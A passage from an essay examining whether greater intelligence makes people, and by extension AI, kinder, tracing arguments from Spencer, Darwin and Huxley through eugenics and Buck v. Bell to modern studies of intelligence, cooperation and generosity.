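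Spencer expected self-interest to remain, because he thought that pure altruism defeats itself. People can make sacrifices only if others are selfish enough to accept them. In his ideal society, people would notice when a friend was giving up too much and refuse to allow it. Large sacrifices outside the family would also become rare, since fewer people would need them, though fires and shipwrecks would still require heroism.

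Spencer's account of moral progress depends on how sympathy grows. Sympathetic people share the pains of others as well as their pleasures, so where misery is common, sympathy hurts more than it pleases, and people become callous. Spencer concluded that sympathy can increase only as suffering decreases. In his view, war dulls sympathy and poverty slows its growth, so peace, voluntary exchange and smaller families have to come first.

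Intelligence plays a secondary role in Spencer's account. He expected people to become better at reading faces and voices and at imagining what others feel. People can use this insight for cruelty as well as kindness, so his argument also depends on social life having taught them to enjoy seeing others happy. He also believed that mental development lowers fertility, which would relieve poverty.

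### Darwin's account of conscience

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin gave intelligence a larger role in explaining morality. He thought that any animal with strong social instincts would "inevitably acquire a moral sense or conscience" once its intellect had developed about as far as ours. According to Piers Hale, in *Charles Darwin, sexual selection and the evolution of other-regarding ethics*, Darwin was responding to Alfred Russel Wallace, the co-discoverer of natural selection, who had denied that it could explain human morality.

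The social instincts must come first. They lead an animal to enjoy company, feel some sympathy and help its group. Natural selection can strengthen them, because communities with many sympathetic members raise more offspring. Intelligence then adds memory and reflection. Hunger and anger are briefly strong and hard to recall vividly afterwards, while the wish for other people's company and approval is nearly always present. A man who stole food when he was hungry remembers the theft after he has eaten, compares it with this lasting wish, and feels regret. Language lets the community tell him what it expects of him, and habit makes it easier to comply.

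In Darwin's clearest illustration, swallows feed their young devotedly, but late in the autumn the urge to migrate can overcome them, and they leave their last nestlings to die. The urge is gone by the end of the journey. If a swallow could not then help picturing its chicks dying of cold in the north, Darwin says, it would feel an agony of remorse.

### The hive-bees

Darwin did not think every intelligent social animal would have the same morality. If people grew up under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried females would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers," as worker bees do, mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. An intelligent bee would still have a conscience, and would presumably feel guilty if it had spared a brother on impulse.

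On this account, intelligence helps to produce a conscience, but the animal's instincts largely determine what that conscience demands. Darwin's bees have strong moral motivation, and even a kind of benevolence, since killing the drones serves the hive. The drones still could not rely on their sisters' intelligence to protect them. The example is an early case of high intelligence combined with values alien to ours, and the bees need not have made any mistake in reasoning.

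Henry Sidgwick, a Cambridge philosopher, objected in 1872 that a "superior bee" would aspire to a milder way of controlling the population. Darwin replied that many human societies had controlled theirs by killing infant girls. This shows that human intelligence has not reliably led to mild methods, but it doesn't settle what a still more intelligent animal would do. Sidgwick may well be right that a superior bee would choose a milder method. To save food, it could arrange for the hive to raise fewer drones instead of raising them and then killing them. But to spare a brother for his own sake, it would need either some sympathy for drones or knowledge of a moral truth that moves any mind that grasps it, and Sidgwick gives no reason to expect either.

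According to the Darwin Correspondence Project, the religious writer Frances Power Cobbe rebuked Darwin for treating the brutality of bees, which kill their brothers, as moral. He answered that bees had acquired these instincts for the good of their community. That explains why bees have the instincts, but Cobbe could still object that his theory made a bee's duty to kill her brother as genuine as any human duty.

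Darwin also describes a human case, reported by a magistrate in Western Australia. An Aboriginal man on the magistrate's farm, whose wife had died of disease, said he had a duty to her to kill a woman of a distant tribe. The magistrate threatened him with prison for life if he did. The man stayed for some months but grew very thin and complained that he could not eat or rest. He then disappeared for more than a year and came back in good health. His other wife said he had killed a woman. If the story is accurate, his conscience worked much as Darwin describes, and it made him feel obliged to kill a stranger.

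### Darwin on wider sympathy

Darwin expected moral progress and gave reason an important part in it. As tribes joined into nations, he thought, people would see by "the simplest reason" that they should extend their sympathy to fellow citizens they had never met. Only an artificial barrier would then keep that sympathy from reaching all nations, though he admitted that breaking the barrier takes a long time. He expected sympathy to reach the lower animals last. He also thought growing knowledge would help people trace the distant effects of their actions and give up harmful customs.

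Darwin's view comes closer than anything in Spencer to the belief that intelligence itself improves people. But reason alone is not enough to widen sympathy as Darwin's argument requires. If sympathy evolved because it helped one community to outdo another, a man could understand that a foreigner suffers just as his neighbour does and still care only for his own side. Darwin himself relied on teaching, example and public opinion to spread the wider sympathy once a few people began to practise it.

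Darwin was more cautious than Spencer about inherited virtue. He thought it probable that children inherit good tendencies to some extent. But he reasoned that if habits could become hereditary, senseless ones, such as a horror of particular foods, should be inherited too, and he had found no evidence that they were.

### Fiske and Drummond on the evolution of love

John Fiske, an American follower of Spencer, proposed a more direct connection between intelligence and love in *Outlines of Cosmic Philosophy* (1874) and popularized it in *The Destiny of Man* (1884). A newly hatched cod can already do most of what a cod needs to do, but an animal that depends on learning is born with much of its mental development still ahead and needs care in the meantime. Fiske argued that as our ancestors became more intelligent, their infancy grew longer. In his account, parents had to stay together to look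 after their children, and the affection this required became the root of morality. In *Through Nature to God* (1899), he went further and argued that love and self-sacrifice have their roots in the universe itself.

Henry Drummond, a Scottish evangelist who taught natural science, made love the main theme of evolution in *The Ascent of Man* (1894). He complained that other writers had described the struggle for life but neglected what he called the struggle for the life of others. He thought this struggle began with reproduction and reached its height in mothers' care for their young. The book offered readers who feared that Darwin had made nature heartless an account of evolution directed by a loving God.

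Fiske's explanation is plausible for humans, but it makes love depend on a helpless childhood, and intelligence does not always come with one. Octopuses learn quickly and solve problems, yet they get no parental care after hatching, mostly live alone, and sometimes eat one another. Love of one's own young also does not have to extend to others. Darwin supposed that lions and tigers sympathize with the suffering of their cubs but not of any other animal. Drummond could cite a tigress hunting for her cubs as an example of the struggle for the life of others, but he would also have to account for the deer she kills to feed them.

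### Huxley on the fittest and the best

In his 1893 lecture *Evolution and Ethics*, the biologist T. H. Huxley attacked the idea that evolution favours goodness. He had defended Darwin in public for more than thirty years, and Andrew Seth, in *Man's Place in the Cosmos* (1893), thought the attack had the air of a recantation. But Huxley still accepted that moral feelings had evolved. He argued that immoral feelings had evolved as well: "The thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist."

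Huxley blamed some of the confusion on the phrase "survival of the fittest," which Spencer had coined in 1864. "Fittest" sounds like "best," but what is fittest depends on the conditions. If the northern hemisphere grew cold enough, the fittest plants there might be lichens and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red. The most self-assertive tend to win the struggle for existence, which Huxley called the cosmic process. Virtue requires people to restrain themselves and help others survive, so he concluded that society improves morally by "combating" the cosmic process.

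Spencer's original argument relied on faculties growing stronger through exercise, and did not need the unfit to die. Huxley's remarks about ruthless competition therefore weaken it less than they do later claims that competition improves people. Huxley's point that lichens might be the fittest survivors in a colder climate is a more serious objection, because creatures that adapt to their conditions become morally better only if the conditions favour something good.

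Huxley also doubted that people could protect themselves by being good. In the "Prolegomena" that he added to *Evolution and Ethics* in 1894, he pointed out that a thief wants to escape punishment, so victims who strictly followed the golden rule and treated him as they would wish to be treated in his place would let him go. He concluded that people can live by the rule only if they are protected by a society that does not follow it.

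In the same essay, Huxley imagines an administrator whose task is to make a colony succeed, and who is as far above the colonists in power and intelligence as they are above their cattle. He exterminates or drives out the native inhabitants. He ensures that every colonist has enough to live on, and provides houses, drains and roads. When the population outgrows the land, he gets rid of the incurably sick, the infirm old, the weak and the excess infants, as a gardener gets rid of surplus plants.

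Huxley criticized people who wanted to improve society by selective breeding, or eugenics. He thought that no human was intelligent enough to choose whom to keep, and that the attempt might destroy the sympathy that holds societies together. Huxley's imagined administrator has all the intelligence he needs, but it does not make him kind. However, Huxley chose the administrator's goal, so a defender of the belief could reply that a mind so far above ours would see that the goal was wrong and reject it.

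Huxley's version of Darwin's bees weakens that reply. A drone with a taste for moral philosophy, he wrote, would notice that worker bees toil for bare subsistence and begin as soon as they emerge from their cells, without experience. Self-interest could not explain this, so the drone would conclude that an eternal moral principle is innate in every bee. A biologist would see a mechanism that the struggle for existence had shaped. Huxley was mocking people who mistake their own strong intuitions for moral truths. A more intelligent drone might recognize the mistake, but he might instead find better arguments for the hive's morality.

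### Whether "more evolved" means "better"

Spencer believed that evolution produces gentler people, and he also wanted to use its direction as a guide to what is right. Sidgwick questioned the second idea in *The Theory of Evolution in its Application to Practice* (1876). Many of his contemporaries thought that a great deal depended on whether conscience had evolved. Sidgwick argued that its evolution can't show which moral principles are true, because all the principles that people have held evolved, the false ones along with any true ones. Developing late doesn't discredit conscience either, since people learned higher mathematics even later, and it is among the most secure knowledge we have.

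Sidgwick then asked what evolutionary progress means. If it means growing complexity, few people would value that for its own sake. If it means a greater capacity to survive and multiply, then high fertility outweighs the finest moral and intellectual gifts, and a simple species that has survived for a very long time may rank above ours. He thought the only satisfactory measure was the happiness of all sentient beings. Evolution might generally increase their happiness, but that would need evidence.

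He returned to Spencer in *Mr. Spencer's ethical system* (1880), where he argued that explaining how a morality arose does not give it authority. He granted that Spencer regarded current morality as defective and that Spencer hoped to establish a truer one.

G. E. Moore, another Cambridge philosopher, criticized Spencer's reasoning in the chapter *Naturalistic Ethics* of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). Spencer argues at length that peaceful, cooperative conduct is more evolved, and then announces that it has gained "ethical sanction." Moore objected that "more evolved" does not mean "better," and that Spencer had left out the most important step, a separate argument that more evolved conduct is better. Moore used the term "naturalistic fallacy" for the mistake of identifying goodness with a natural property, such as being pleasant or more evolved.

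Moore admitted that Spencer's main view was probably a different one, that pleasure is the only good and evolution is a reliable sign of how to get more of it. But Spencer also says that more evolved conduct is better if it produces more life and life is pleasant on the whole, and Moore showed that these views conflict. Suppose one way of living supports 100 people with 10 units of pleasure each, and another supports 400 people with 2 units each. The second produces four times as much life, all of it pleasant on balance, but only 800 units of pleasure compared with 1,000, so it is worse if pleasure is the only good.

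Sidgwick and Moore weakened Spencer's ethics more than his prediction of moral progress. Someone can value kindness for reasons unrelated to evolution and then ask whether evolution makes people kinder. Moore saw no fallacy in saying that evolution has in fact brought improvement. Spencer's prediction needs only a factual claim of that sort, so it is more vulnerable to Huxley's objection that conditions may favour bad traits as easily as good ones.

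### Dewey's and Kropotkin's replies

Leslie Stephen, in *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence* (1893), worried that humanity might lose Huxley's fight against the cosmos. The American philosopher John Dewey denied that there was such a fight. In an 1898 article also titled *Evolution and Ethics*, he pointed out that a gardener uses one part of nature, such as water, to control another, rather than opposing nature as a whole. He also argued that fitness depends on the whole environment, which for humans now includes laws, customs and other people's expectations, so the ferocity that helps a tiger in the jungle makes a person unfit for life in a town.

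Dewey imagines an early tribe that is considering whether to kill its sick and old so that it can fight better. Its leader objects that caring for the helpless will teach the tribe to plan ahead and save, and will bind its members so closely that no tribe that cared less could withstand them. If so, kindness would help the tribe in the struggle for existence.

Intelligence matters more in Dewey's account than in Spencer's. Animals adapt when those with lucky variations survive and the rest die, whereas people can foresee a change and adjust their habits in time. Education and public opinion can do within one generation what natural selection does over many. Dewey also rejected Spencer's final state of perfect adaptation as an "insipid millennium." He thought that conditions will keep changing and that today's best habits will eventually become obstacles.

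Dewey's claim that the unfit are, in practice, the antisocial would count an abolitionist in a slaveholding society as unfit, because he breaks the law and outrages his neighbours. Dewey could reply that fitness includes readiness for the changes to come, so the abolitionist was fitter than he seemed. But then nobody can tell who is fit until the changes have happened, and if the slaveholders had won their war, they would have been the fit ones. Dewey's tribal leader likewise defends kindness within the tribe as a way to defeat other tribes.

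Peter Kropotkin, a Russian geographer and anarchist, thought Huxley had misdescribed nature. In 1890, three years before Huxley's lecture, he began publishing articles in reply to Huxley's essay *The Struggle for Existence in Human Society* (1888), which Clark University's *Jungle versus Garden* places among Huxley's earlier disagreements with Spencer. Kropotkin collected the articles in *Mutual Aid* (1902). As a young man in Siberia, he had seen animals struggle against snow and frost, but little of the bitter competition within species that he had expected. He argued that animals that help one another survive better than those that do not, and that living together also develops their intelligence. If so, sociable animals may often be intelligent because they live together, and intelligence need not have made them sociable.

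Kropotkin did not base mutual aid on love, observing that a man who grabs a bucket and runs to a burning house often does not know the person who lives there. Biologists now agree with him that cooperation is widespread and can evolve by natural selection. But animals can also cooperate to kill. Darwin noted that wolves hunt in packs and that pelicans fish together.

### What is left of Spencer's case

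Spencer's explanation of how sympathy grows does not depend on his mistaken view of heredity or his excessive confidence about perfection. People who live in peace, trade with strangers and face punishment for violence have good reason to control their tempers and find out what others want. Their children can learn the same habits by imitation and teaching. If gentler people also raise more children under these conditions, natural selection may slowly add to the effect. This tendency is plausible in beings that already have social instincts, but it lasts only as long as the conditions do. A long war could reverse it, as Spencer's own account implies.

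Spencer's claim is mainly about how people live, and much less about how intelligent they are. If he is right, a people that lives by trade should become more sympathetic than an equally intelligent people that lives by raiding. If the raiders became more intelligent, they might only get better at raiding.

Spencer saw that the improvement he described had barely reached the colonies. In *The Data of Ethics* he admitted that "civilized" nations had made little progress in how they treated other peoples, and remarked with some bitterness that they did not kill many more people than seemed needful. Settlers depended on each other's goodwill and had to answer to settler courts, but they usually had much less to fear from the people whose land they took, and so much less reason to adapt to living with them.

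## Ranking people and societies by intelligence

Spencer thought that social life was slowly changing people's feelings. In the first volume of *History of Civilization in England* (1857), the English historian Henry Thomas Buckle argued instead that Europeans had become less cruel because they knew more. He thought that feelings had contributed almost nothing to this change and that moral principles had stayed the same.

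### Buckle's argument from unchanging morals

Buckle set the question up as a search for a cause:

1. The way people behave toward one another changes from age to age.
2. Only two things could explain the change: moral principles and feelings, or knowledge.
3. Moral principles have hardly changed in thousands of years. The ancients already knew that they should do good to others, forgive their enemies and restrain their passions.
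4. A cause that stays the same cannot produce an effect that changes.
5. The growth of knowledge must therefore explain the change.

Buckle's first case was religious persecution, which he considered the greatest evil people had ever inflicted on one another. Marcus Aurelius, a kind and honest emperor, persecuted the Christians. Commodus and Elagabalus, whom Buckle called the most depraved of the emperors, left them alone because they cared only about their own pleasures. The Spanish inquisitors were mostly men of integrity, and even the historian Llorente, who hated the Inquisition and had read its private papers, did not accuse them of bad character. They persecuted heretics because they sincerely believed that heresy led to damnation. Buckle concluded that good intentions make an ignorant ruler more dangerous, since fear or self-interest can at least restrain a selfish one.

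His second case was war, which had become rarer only recently, although moralists had known for centuries that defensive wars are just and offensive wars unjust. Buckle attributed the change to knowledge, which creates merchants, lawyers, manufacturers and scholars, who have an interest in peace and can outweigh the soldiers. He blamed the Crimean War, which ended nearly forty years of peace between the great powers, on the backwardness of Russia and Turkey. He thought Russians were no less moral than the English, but "unintellectual." In England, he wrote, the love of war was "as a national taste, utterly extinct." In the year he published this, British troops were fighting China over trade and had begun to put down a rebellion in India with mass executions.

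The argument's weak point is its third step. A principle can stay the same while more people obey it, or while people apply it more widely. Christian slaveholders knew that they should love their neighbours, but they did not count their slaves among them. *Among My Favorites*, an essay on Buckle, notes that W. E. H. Lecky, J. S. Mill and Spencer all thought that morals had progressed, citing religious freedom, the rejection of torture and the abolition of slavery. Buckle could answer that new knowledge produced the wider application. That explains the end of witch trials well, since they ended largely because educated people stopped believing in witches. It works less well for slavery, because the Greeks who enslaved other Greeks already knew that their slaves were human beings like themselves.

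Even if Buckle was right, he had shown only that knowledge makes people less harmful. His inquisitors already wanted to do good but lacked true beliefs. His argument therefore supports the step from intelligence to moral knowledge, at least if moral knowledge includes knowing the consequences of one's actions. It gives no reason to think that knowledge will make selfish people kind.

### Ranking nations and ruling them

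Anyone who believes that knowledge makes societies good can also rank societies by how much they know. Condorcet opened his Tenth Epoch by asking whether every nation would one day reach the condition of the most enlightened peoples, "such as the French and the AngloAmericans." He placed "the barbarism of African tribes" and "the ignorance of savages" far below them. At the time, the Anglo-Americans held about 700,000 people in slavery. Condorcet opposed slavery, but because he ranked peoples by enlightenment, he placed a slaveholding nation far above the African peoples it enslaved.

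Condorcet thought that the gap would close. Buckle saw no good reason to believe that a baby born in the most civilized part of Europe had better faculties than one born in the "wildest region of a barbarous country." But as Merz (1906) points out, he confined intellectual progress to Europe because he thought that nature was more powerful than the human mind elsewhere. The anthropologist E. B. Tylor wrote in *Primitive Culture* (1871) that few people would dispute the following order of culture, from lowest to highest: Australian, Tahitian, Aztec, Chinese, Italian.

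Such rankings helped justify empire. Mill, who worked for the East India Company for 35 years, wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that despotism is a legitimate way to govern "barbarians," provided it aims to improve them and does so. After the First World War, the League of Nations handed Germany's colonies and much of the Ottoman Empire to "advanced nations," which were to look after the inhabitants as a "sacred trust of civilisation."

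This justification depends on the last of the four steps, that good conduct includes treating the weaker party well. Colonial rule in the Congo tested that step severely. In 1885 King Leopold II of Belgium, then one of the world's most industrialized countries, gained control of the territory after promising to improve the lives of its people. His agents forced villagers to collect rubber by taking their families hostage, and soldiers cut off hands. Millions of people died from violence, hunger and disease. Educated Europeans also exposed these crimes, and the outcry forced Leopold to give up the colony in 1908. Knowledge of the crimes did eventually help the Congolese, but mostly when it reached people who weren't profiting from rubber.

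### Galton, Goddard and Terman

Francis Galton, Darwin's cousin, turned from ranking societies to ranking the people in them. He rejected Buckle's view that circumstances account for the differences. In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), he estimated the average ability of various peoples from the number of eminent men each had produced. He put the ancient Athenians nearly two grades above the British of his day, and Africans about two grades below. In 1883 he coined the word "eugenics" for the kind of selective breeding that Huxley later criticized. The Athenians were Galton's favourite example, but they do not support the belief that intelligence improves morals, because he blamed their decline partly on lax morality.

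Galton was also the first to try to measure intelligence, according to Henry Minton's introduction to Binet and Simon's *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals* (1905). He tested how sharp people's senses were, but this revealed little about their ability to reason. In France, Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon instead gave children increasingly difficult problems and expressed the result as a mental age. The psychologist Henry Goddard brought their test to the United States, where Lewis Terman of Stanford University revised it.

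Terman (1916), in *The Uses of Intelligence Tests*, explicitly tied morality to intelligence. Morality, he wrote, depends on the ability to foresee and weigh the consequences of one's actions, and on the willingness and capacity to restrain oneself. He thought that some intelligent people become criminals because they have foresight without restraint. But restraint requires foresight, he argued, so people of very low intelligence, who lack foresight, cannot have restraint either. He wrote that moral judgment, like judgment in business or any other higher form of thinking, "is a function of intelligence." Terman concluded that all "feeble-minded" people are at least potential criminals.

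At most, this argument shows that morality requires some intelligence. A person needs some foresight to see that a lie will hurt someone, but it does not follow that someone with twice as much foresight will lie less. Terman also set the intelligence required implausibly high. He wrote that an adult with the intelligence of a ten-year-old will inevitably become delinquent unless friends or relatives keep watch, but many ten-year-olds are honest and considerate.

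Terman's evidence came mostly from prisons and reform schools. Investigators had judged 36 percent of the girls at one Ohio reformatory feeble-minded, 28 percent at a school in Pennsylvania, at least 16 percent at a home for women in New York, and at least 95 percent of a group of Massachusetts prisoners. Terman called these differences "minor discrepancies," but they suggest that the investigators were not all measuring the same thing. Nobody had tested the 564 Chicago prostitutes he cited, but he inferred that half or more were feeble-minded, partly because only 3 percent had gone beyond the fifth grade. None of these surveys compared the inmates with equally poor and badly schooled people who had stayed out of trouble.

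Terman also relied on Goddard's book *The Kallikak Family* (1912). Goddard traced two lines of descent from a soldier in the American Revolution, whom he called by the pseudonym Martin Kallikak. One line supposedly began with a feeble-minded girl he met in a tavern, and the other with his respectable wife. Goddard counted 143 feeble-minded people, 24 alcoholics and 8 brothel keepers among the tavern girl's 480 descendants. Among the wife's 496 descendants, he found no feeble-minded people or criminals, and only two alcoholics. His fieldworkers had assessed many of these people from neighbours' memories, sometimes long after they had died. Genealogists later found that the man at the head of the "bad" line was the legitimate child of a different couple. Even a correct family tree could not have separated the effects of heredity from those of upbringing, because one branch grew up in poverty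 and the other among doctors, lawyers and landowners.

### Sterilization and *Buck v. Bell*

Terman predicted that the tests would soon bring tens of thousands of people under "the surveillance and protection of society," and that this would reduce crime and the number of children these people had. Supporters of eugenics already favoured locking such people away, and Crump Lab's *Intelligence testing* explains that they saw the tests as a way to do it more efficiently.

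Many states went further and sterilized people by force. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court upheld a Virginia law that allowed the superintendents of certain institutions to sterilize inmates with supposedly hereditary "insanity or imbecility." Carrie Buck, who was eighteen when a lower court heard her case, and her mother both lived in one of these institutions. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes described the two women and Carrie's baby as feeble-minded and wrote, "Three generations of imbeciles are enough." He argued that the nation sometimes asks its best citizens for their lives, so it may ask a smaller sacrifice of people who "sap the strength of the State." He also argued that society would do better to prevent the birth of "degenerate offspring" than to wait and execute them for their crimes.

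The evidence about the third generation was a social worker's impression that the baby did not look quite normal. The girl later made the honour roll, before dying at eight. According to Teaching American History's introduction to *Buck v. Bell*, 31 states eventually had programs that sterilized almost 70,000 people in total, about 20,000 of them in California. The Court has never formally overruled the decision, though the *Buck v. Bell* entry on Encyclopedia.com says later opinions have all but done so.

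Both Goddard and Terman changed their minds to some extent. In 1928 Goddard withdrew his claims that feeble-mindedness was incurable and that people with it generally needed to live in institutions. According to a National Academy of Sciences memoir, Terman gave the environment more weight as scientific opinion shifted.

Holmes was among the most learned judges in American history, and seven of his eight colleagues agreed with him. They believed that less intelligent people were morally dangerous, which made it easier to treat a harmless young woman cruelly. The case is relevant to the fourth step because it shows how ranking people by intelligence can weaken the concern that those at the top feel for those at the bottom.

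### The character of gifted children

Terman also studied children at the high end of the scale. His 1916 chapter reports on 31 children whose mental age was at least a quarter above their actual age. For 19 of them, his informants listed only favourable moral traits. They listed unfavourable traits for eight, including a child who was "cruel to animals" and another who was "untruthful," and gave no answer for four. Most of the informants were the children's teachers, who may have thought better of pupils who did well in class. Terman gave no figures for ordinary children, so it is hard to say whether eight out of 27 is low.

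Terman began a much larger study in the 1920s, following more than 1,500 children with IQs mostly above 135. He tested hundreds of them for honesty and moral judgment, and concluded that the average gifted child of nine scored as well as an ordinary fourteen-year-old. As adults, few of them committed crimes. But Terman had found most of his subjects by asking teachers to name their brightest pupils, and teachers are likely to overlook a clever child who lies or fights. The children also came disproportionately from white, middle-class families in Californian cities. Few children from such homes became criminals anyway, and he had no comparison group of children with the same background but ordinary scores. He also wrote letters of recommendation for some of his subjects, which may have improved the outcomes he was measuring.

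Leta Hollingworth, a psychologist at Columbia University, studied twelve children with IQs above 180. Her book about them came out in 1942, after her death. She found them unusually truthful and concerned about right and wrong, but twelve children whom a sympathetic psychologist knew personally cannot establish a general rule. She also noticed that very bright children can become impatient and contemptuous toward people who think more slowly, and she thought that learning to "suffer fools gladly" was one of their hardest lessons.

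Alan Thompson, an AI consultant who used to advise the families of gifted children, treats these findings as evidence about machines. *Solace* (Thompson, 2025) argues that "the smarter someone is, the kinder they tend to be," and that superintelligent AI will follow the same pattern. He links children and machines mainly through the Defining Issues Test, in which people read moral dilemmas and rank the considerations that matter most. The Australian researcher Miraca Gross gave the test to exceptionally gifted children, and Microsoft researchers later gave it to language models.

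| Who took the test | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 55.68 |
| Jonathon, a child with an IQ of 170 | 50 |
| Fred, a child with an IQ of 163 | 48 |
| GPT-3.5 | 47.41 |
| Average university student | 44.1 |
| GPT-3 | 29.84 |
| Average high school student | 28.7 |

The test measures how people reason about a dilemma, so a high score supports only the claim that intelligence brings moral knowledge. A swindler could recognize the most principled consideration and rank it first. Thompson also generalizes too quickly from children to machines. He attributes the crimes of Ted Kaczynski, who had an IQ of 167 and killed three people with home-made bombs, to the trauma of a hospital stay in infancy. He adds that AI is safe from such damage because it does not suffer as humans do. But if early care determines whether a brilliant child becomes kind, then kindness depends on something besides intelligence,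 which a machine that never had a childhood might lack.

### Intelligence and generosity in adults

Better evidence comes from Sweden, where nearly all young men used to take an intelligence test for military service. In *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior*, Elinder and Erixson (2023) matched the scores of 1.2 million men born between 1951 and 1979 with official records, from decades later, of their gifts to major charities, voting in the 2009 European election, and ownership of environmentally friendly cars. They then compared twins within 5,890 pairs to remove the effects of growing up in different families.

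| Behaviour | Increase in probability for a score one standard deviation higher | The same, comparing twins |
|---|---|---|
| Giving to charity | 41% | 26% |
| Voting | 30% | 11% |
| Owning an eco-friendly car | 14% | 13% |

One standard deviation is about 15 IQ points. The percentages are relative, so if 10 in 100 men with average scores gave to charity, about 14 in 100 men who scored 15 points higher would. Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* (2025) reports nearly the same figures from the published version of the study. Differences in income and education explained only a small part of the twin results.

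This is the best evidence that more intelligent people help others more, but the measures are narrow. A man counted as a giver if tax records showed a single gift of about 20 dollars in four years, and the records did not cover informal help, such as caring for a sick neighbour. Elinder and Erixson do not claim that these behaviours are mainly unselfish, and a man may well vote to lower his own taxes. Many of the twins were presumably fraternal, so they also differed genetically in ways other than intelligence. The study measured conduct and provides little evidence about whether the more intelligent men knew more about morality or cared more about it. Elinder and Erixson did find that more intelligent men described themselves as more altruistic, but in a sample of only about 600.

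Laboratory studies are less consistent. Elinder and Erixson review experiments in which people divide money or contribute to a common fund. They cite four in which more intelligent people gave less, two that found no difference, and three in which more intelligent people gave more. In *Intelligence and Prosocial Behavior*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2012) found that smarter children were more generous than others in complicated tasks but not in simple ones. This is consistent with the idea that intelligence helps children see what a situation calls for but adds little when the choice is obvious.

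Other researchers have asked whether thinking harder makes people kinder. The meta-analysis *Altruism, fast and slow?* combines 60 experiments, with more than 12,000 participants in total, in which experimenters pushed some people to decide by intuition, for example by hurrying them. Intuition made people more selfish in 57 percent of the experiments and more generous in the other 43 percent, and the overall effect was indistinguishable from zero. People who stop to think may remember someone else's need, but they may also find an excuse for ignoring it.

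Intelligence may affect how people help more than how much they help. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (2026) examines whether people help fairly and effectively, for instance by giving where the money does the most good. People who reasoned better and people with more empathy generally did better on these measures. The links with self-reported ordinary helpfulness were often weaker and sometimes negative.

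People with higher cognitive ability also express somewhat less prejudice, with a correlation of about −0.19 across dozens of studies. But the psychologists Mark Brandt and Jarret Crawford found in 2016 that this depends on which groups researchers ask about. In their American data, people with higher ability were about as prejudiced as others overall, but they directed more of their dislike at conservative and conventional groups, such as Christian fundamentalists.

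### Cooperation in repeated games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2016) used a version in which each player earned 48 points if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 50 and the other player 12. Defecting always earns more in a single round, but two players who meet repeatedly can do better by cooperating and punishing defection.

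Proto and his colleagues ran their experiments, which also included other games, with 792 participants, mostly British university students. They measured intelligence with a test of visual patterns and put high scorers and low scorers into separate groups without telling the participants. After each round, a pair had a 75 percent chance of playing another. Both groups began with similar rates of cooperation. By the end, the high scorers cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time and the low scorers about 40 percent.

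The high scorers do not seem to have been nicer. The two groups were equally likely to say that they cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel good. The low scorers more often defected just after both players had cooperated, which gained them two points but lost them a profitable partner. When the researchers lowered the chance of another round to 50 percent, cooperation was low in nearly all sessions, whatever the players' intelligence.

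The payoffs help to explain this. Suppose a player's partner cooperates until betrayed and then always defects. With a 75 percent chance of continuing, a pair plays four rounds on average, so steady cooperation earns 4 × 48 = 192 points and constant defection earns 50 + 3 × 25 = 125. With a 50 percent chance, the pair plays two rounds on average, and the two strategies earn 96 and 75. The gain from cooperating with such a partner therefore drops from 67 points to 21, while the loss from trusting someone who always defects remains 13. The more intelligent players cooperated much more than the less intelligent ones only when the gain was large.

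*Mindfulness may be associated with less prosocial engagement among high intelligence individuals* cites a meta-analysis of similar games at American colleges, in which each 100-point increase in a college's average SAT score was associated with 5 to 8 percent more cooperation. The pattern is different when nobody expects future consequences. According to *Individual Characteristics vs. Experience*, Yamagishi and colleagues found that people who consistently maximized their own earnings had higher IQs than others, and may have behaved selfishly only because they had no future consequences to consider.

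These results fit Condorcet's claim that people often harm others by misjudging their own interest. More intelligent players see further ahead, and they behave better when doing so benefits them. The evidence therefore concerns how people behave, and it does not support the claim that knowing what is right motivates people to do it.

A later experiment bears more directly on how the more intelligent treat the less intelligent. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, had 100 people play the same prisoner's dilemma. In some sessions, players could see their own test score and their partner's approximate score. By the tenth match, the share of players who opened by cooperating was about 15 percentage points lower in these sessions than in the others. The difference came from players who knew they had outscored their partner,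 and the lower scorers more often ended up with 12 points. The published version, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2024), attributes this to a lack of trust in less able partners. The higher scorers eventually found that defecting did not benefit them and went back to cooperating. In another game, where players had to agree on one of two very unequal outcomes, the higher scorers gave way more often. Players who know they are cleverer may therefore exploit their partner or be generous, depending on the game.

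### Ethics professors

Studying ethicists is one way to test how moral knowledge affects conduct. In *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. They asked about eight topics, including voting, giving to charity, donating blood and organs, answering students' emails and keeping in touch with one's mother. For some of these, they could check the answers against records of the professors' behavior.

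The ethicists held themselves and others to somewhat stricter standards. But Schwitzgebel (2011) reported in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* that they did not behave significantly better than both comparison groups on any issue. Their conduct matched their stated views more closely than other professors' did on voting, and less closely on charity. Schwitzgebel and Rust conclude in *The Behavior of Ethicists*, a summary of their research, that ethicists on average behave no differently from other professors.

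This is evidence against a strong link between moral knowledge and conduct. It is weaker evidence about intelligence, because everyone surveyed was a professor, and ethicists are not obviously cleverer than chemists. Ethicists may also know less about how to behave well than their expertise suggests, since a scholar can spend a career on the meaning of "good" without learning how to be a better father. And some people may go into ethics because they find it hard to behave well, which could hide a benefit of studying it.

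### Educated men in the Nazi government

Before the main Nuremberg trial, the American psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave 21 leading Nazis a German version of a standard IQ test. They averaged 128, higher than about 97 percent of the population. Hjalmar Schacht, the former economics minister, came first with 143, and the tribunal acquitted him. Arthur Seyss-Inquart, who had governed the occupied Netherlands while the Germans deported most of its Jews to their deaths, scored 141. The tribunal sentenced him to hang. Hermann Göring scored 138. Julius Streicher, who published violently antisemitic propaganda, came last with 106.

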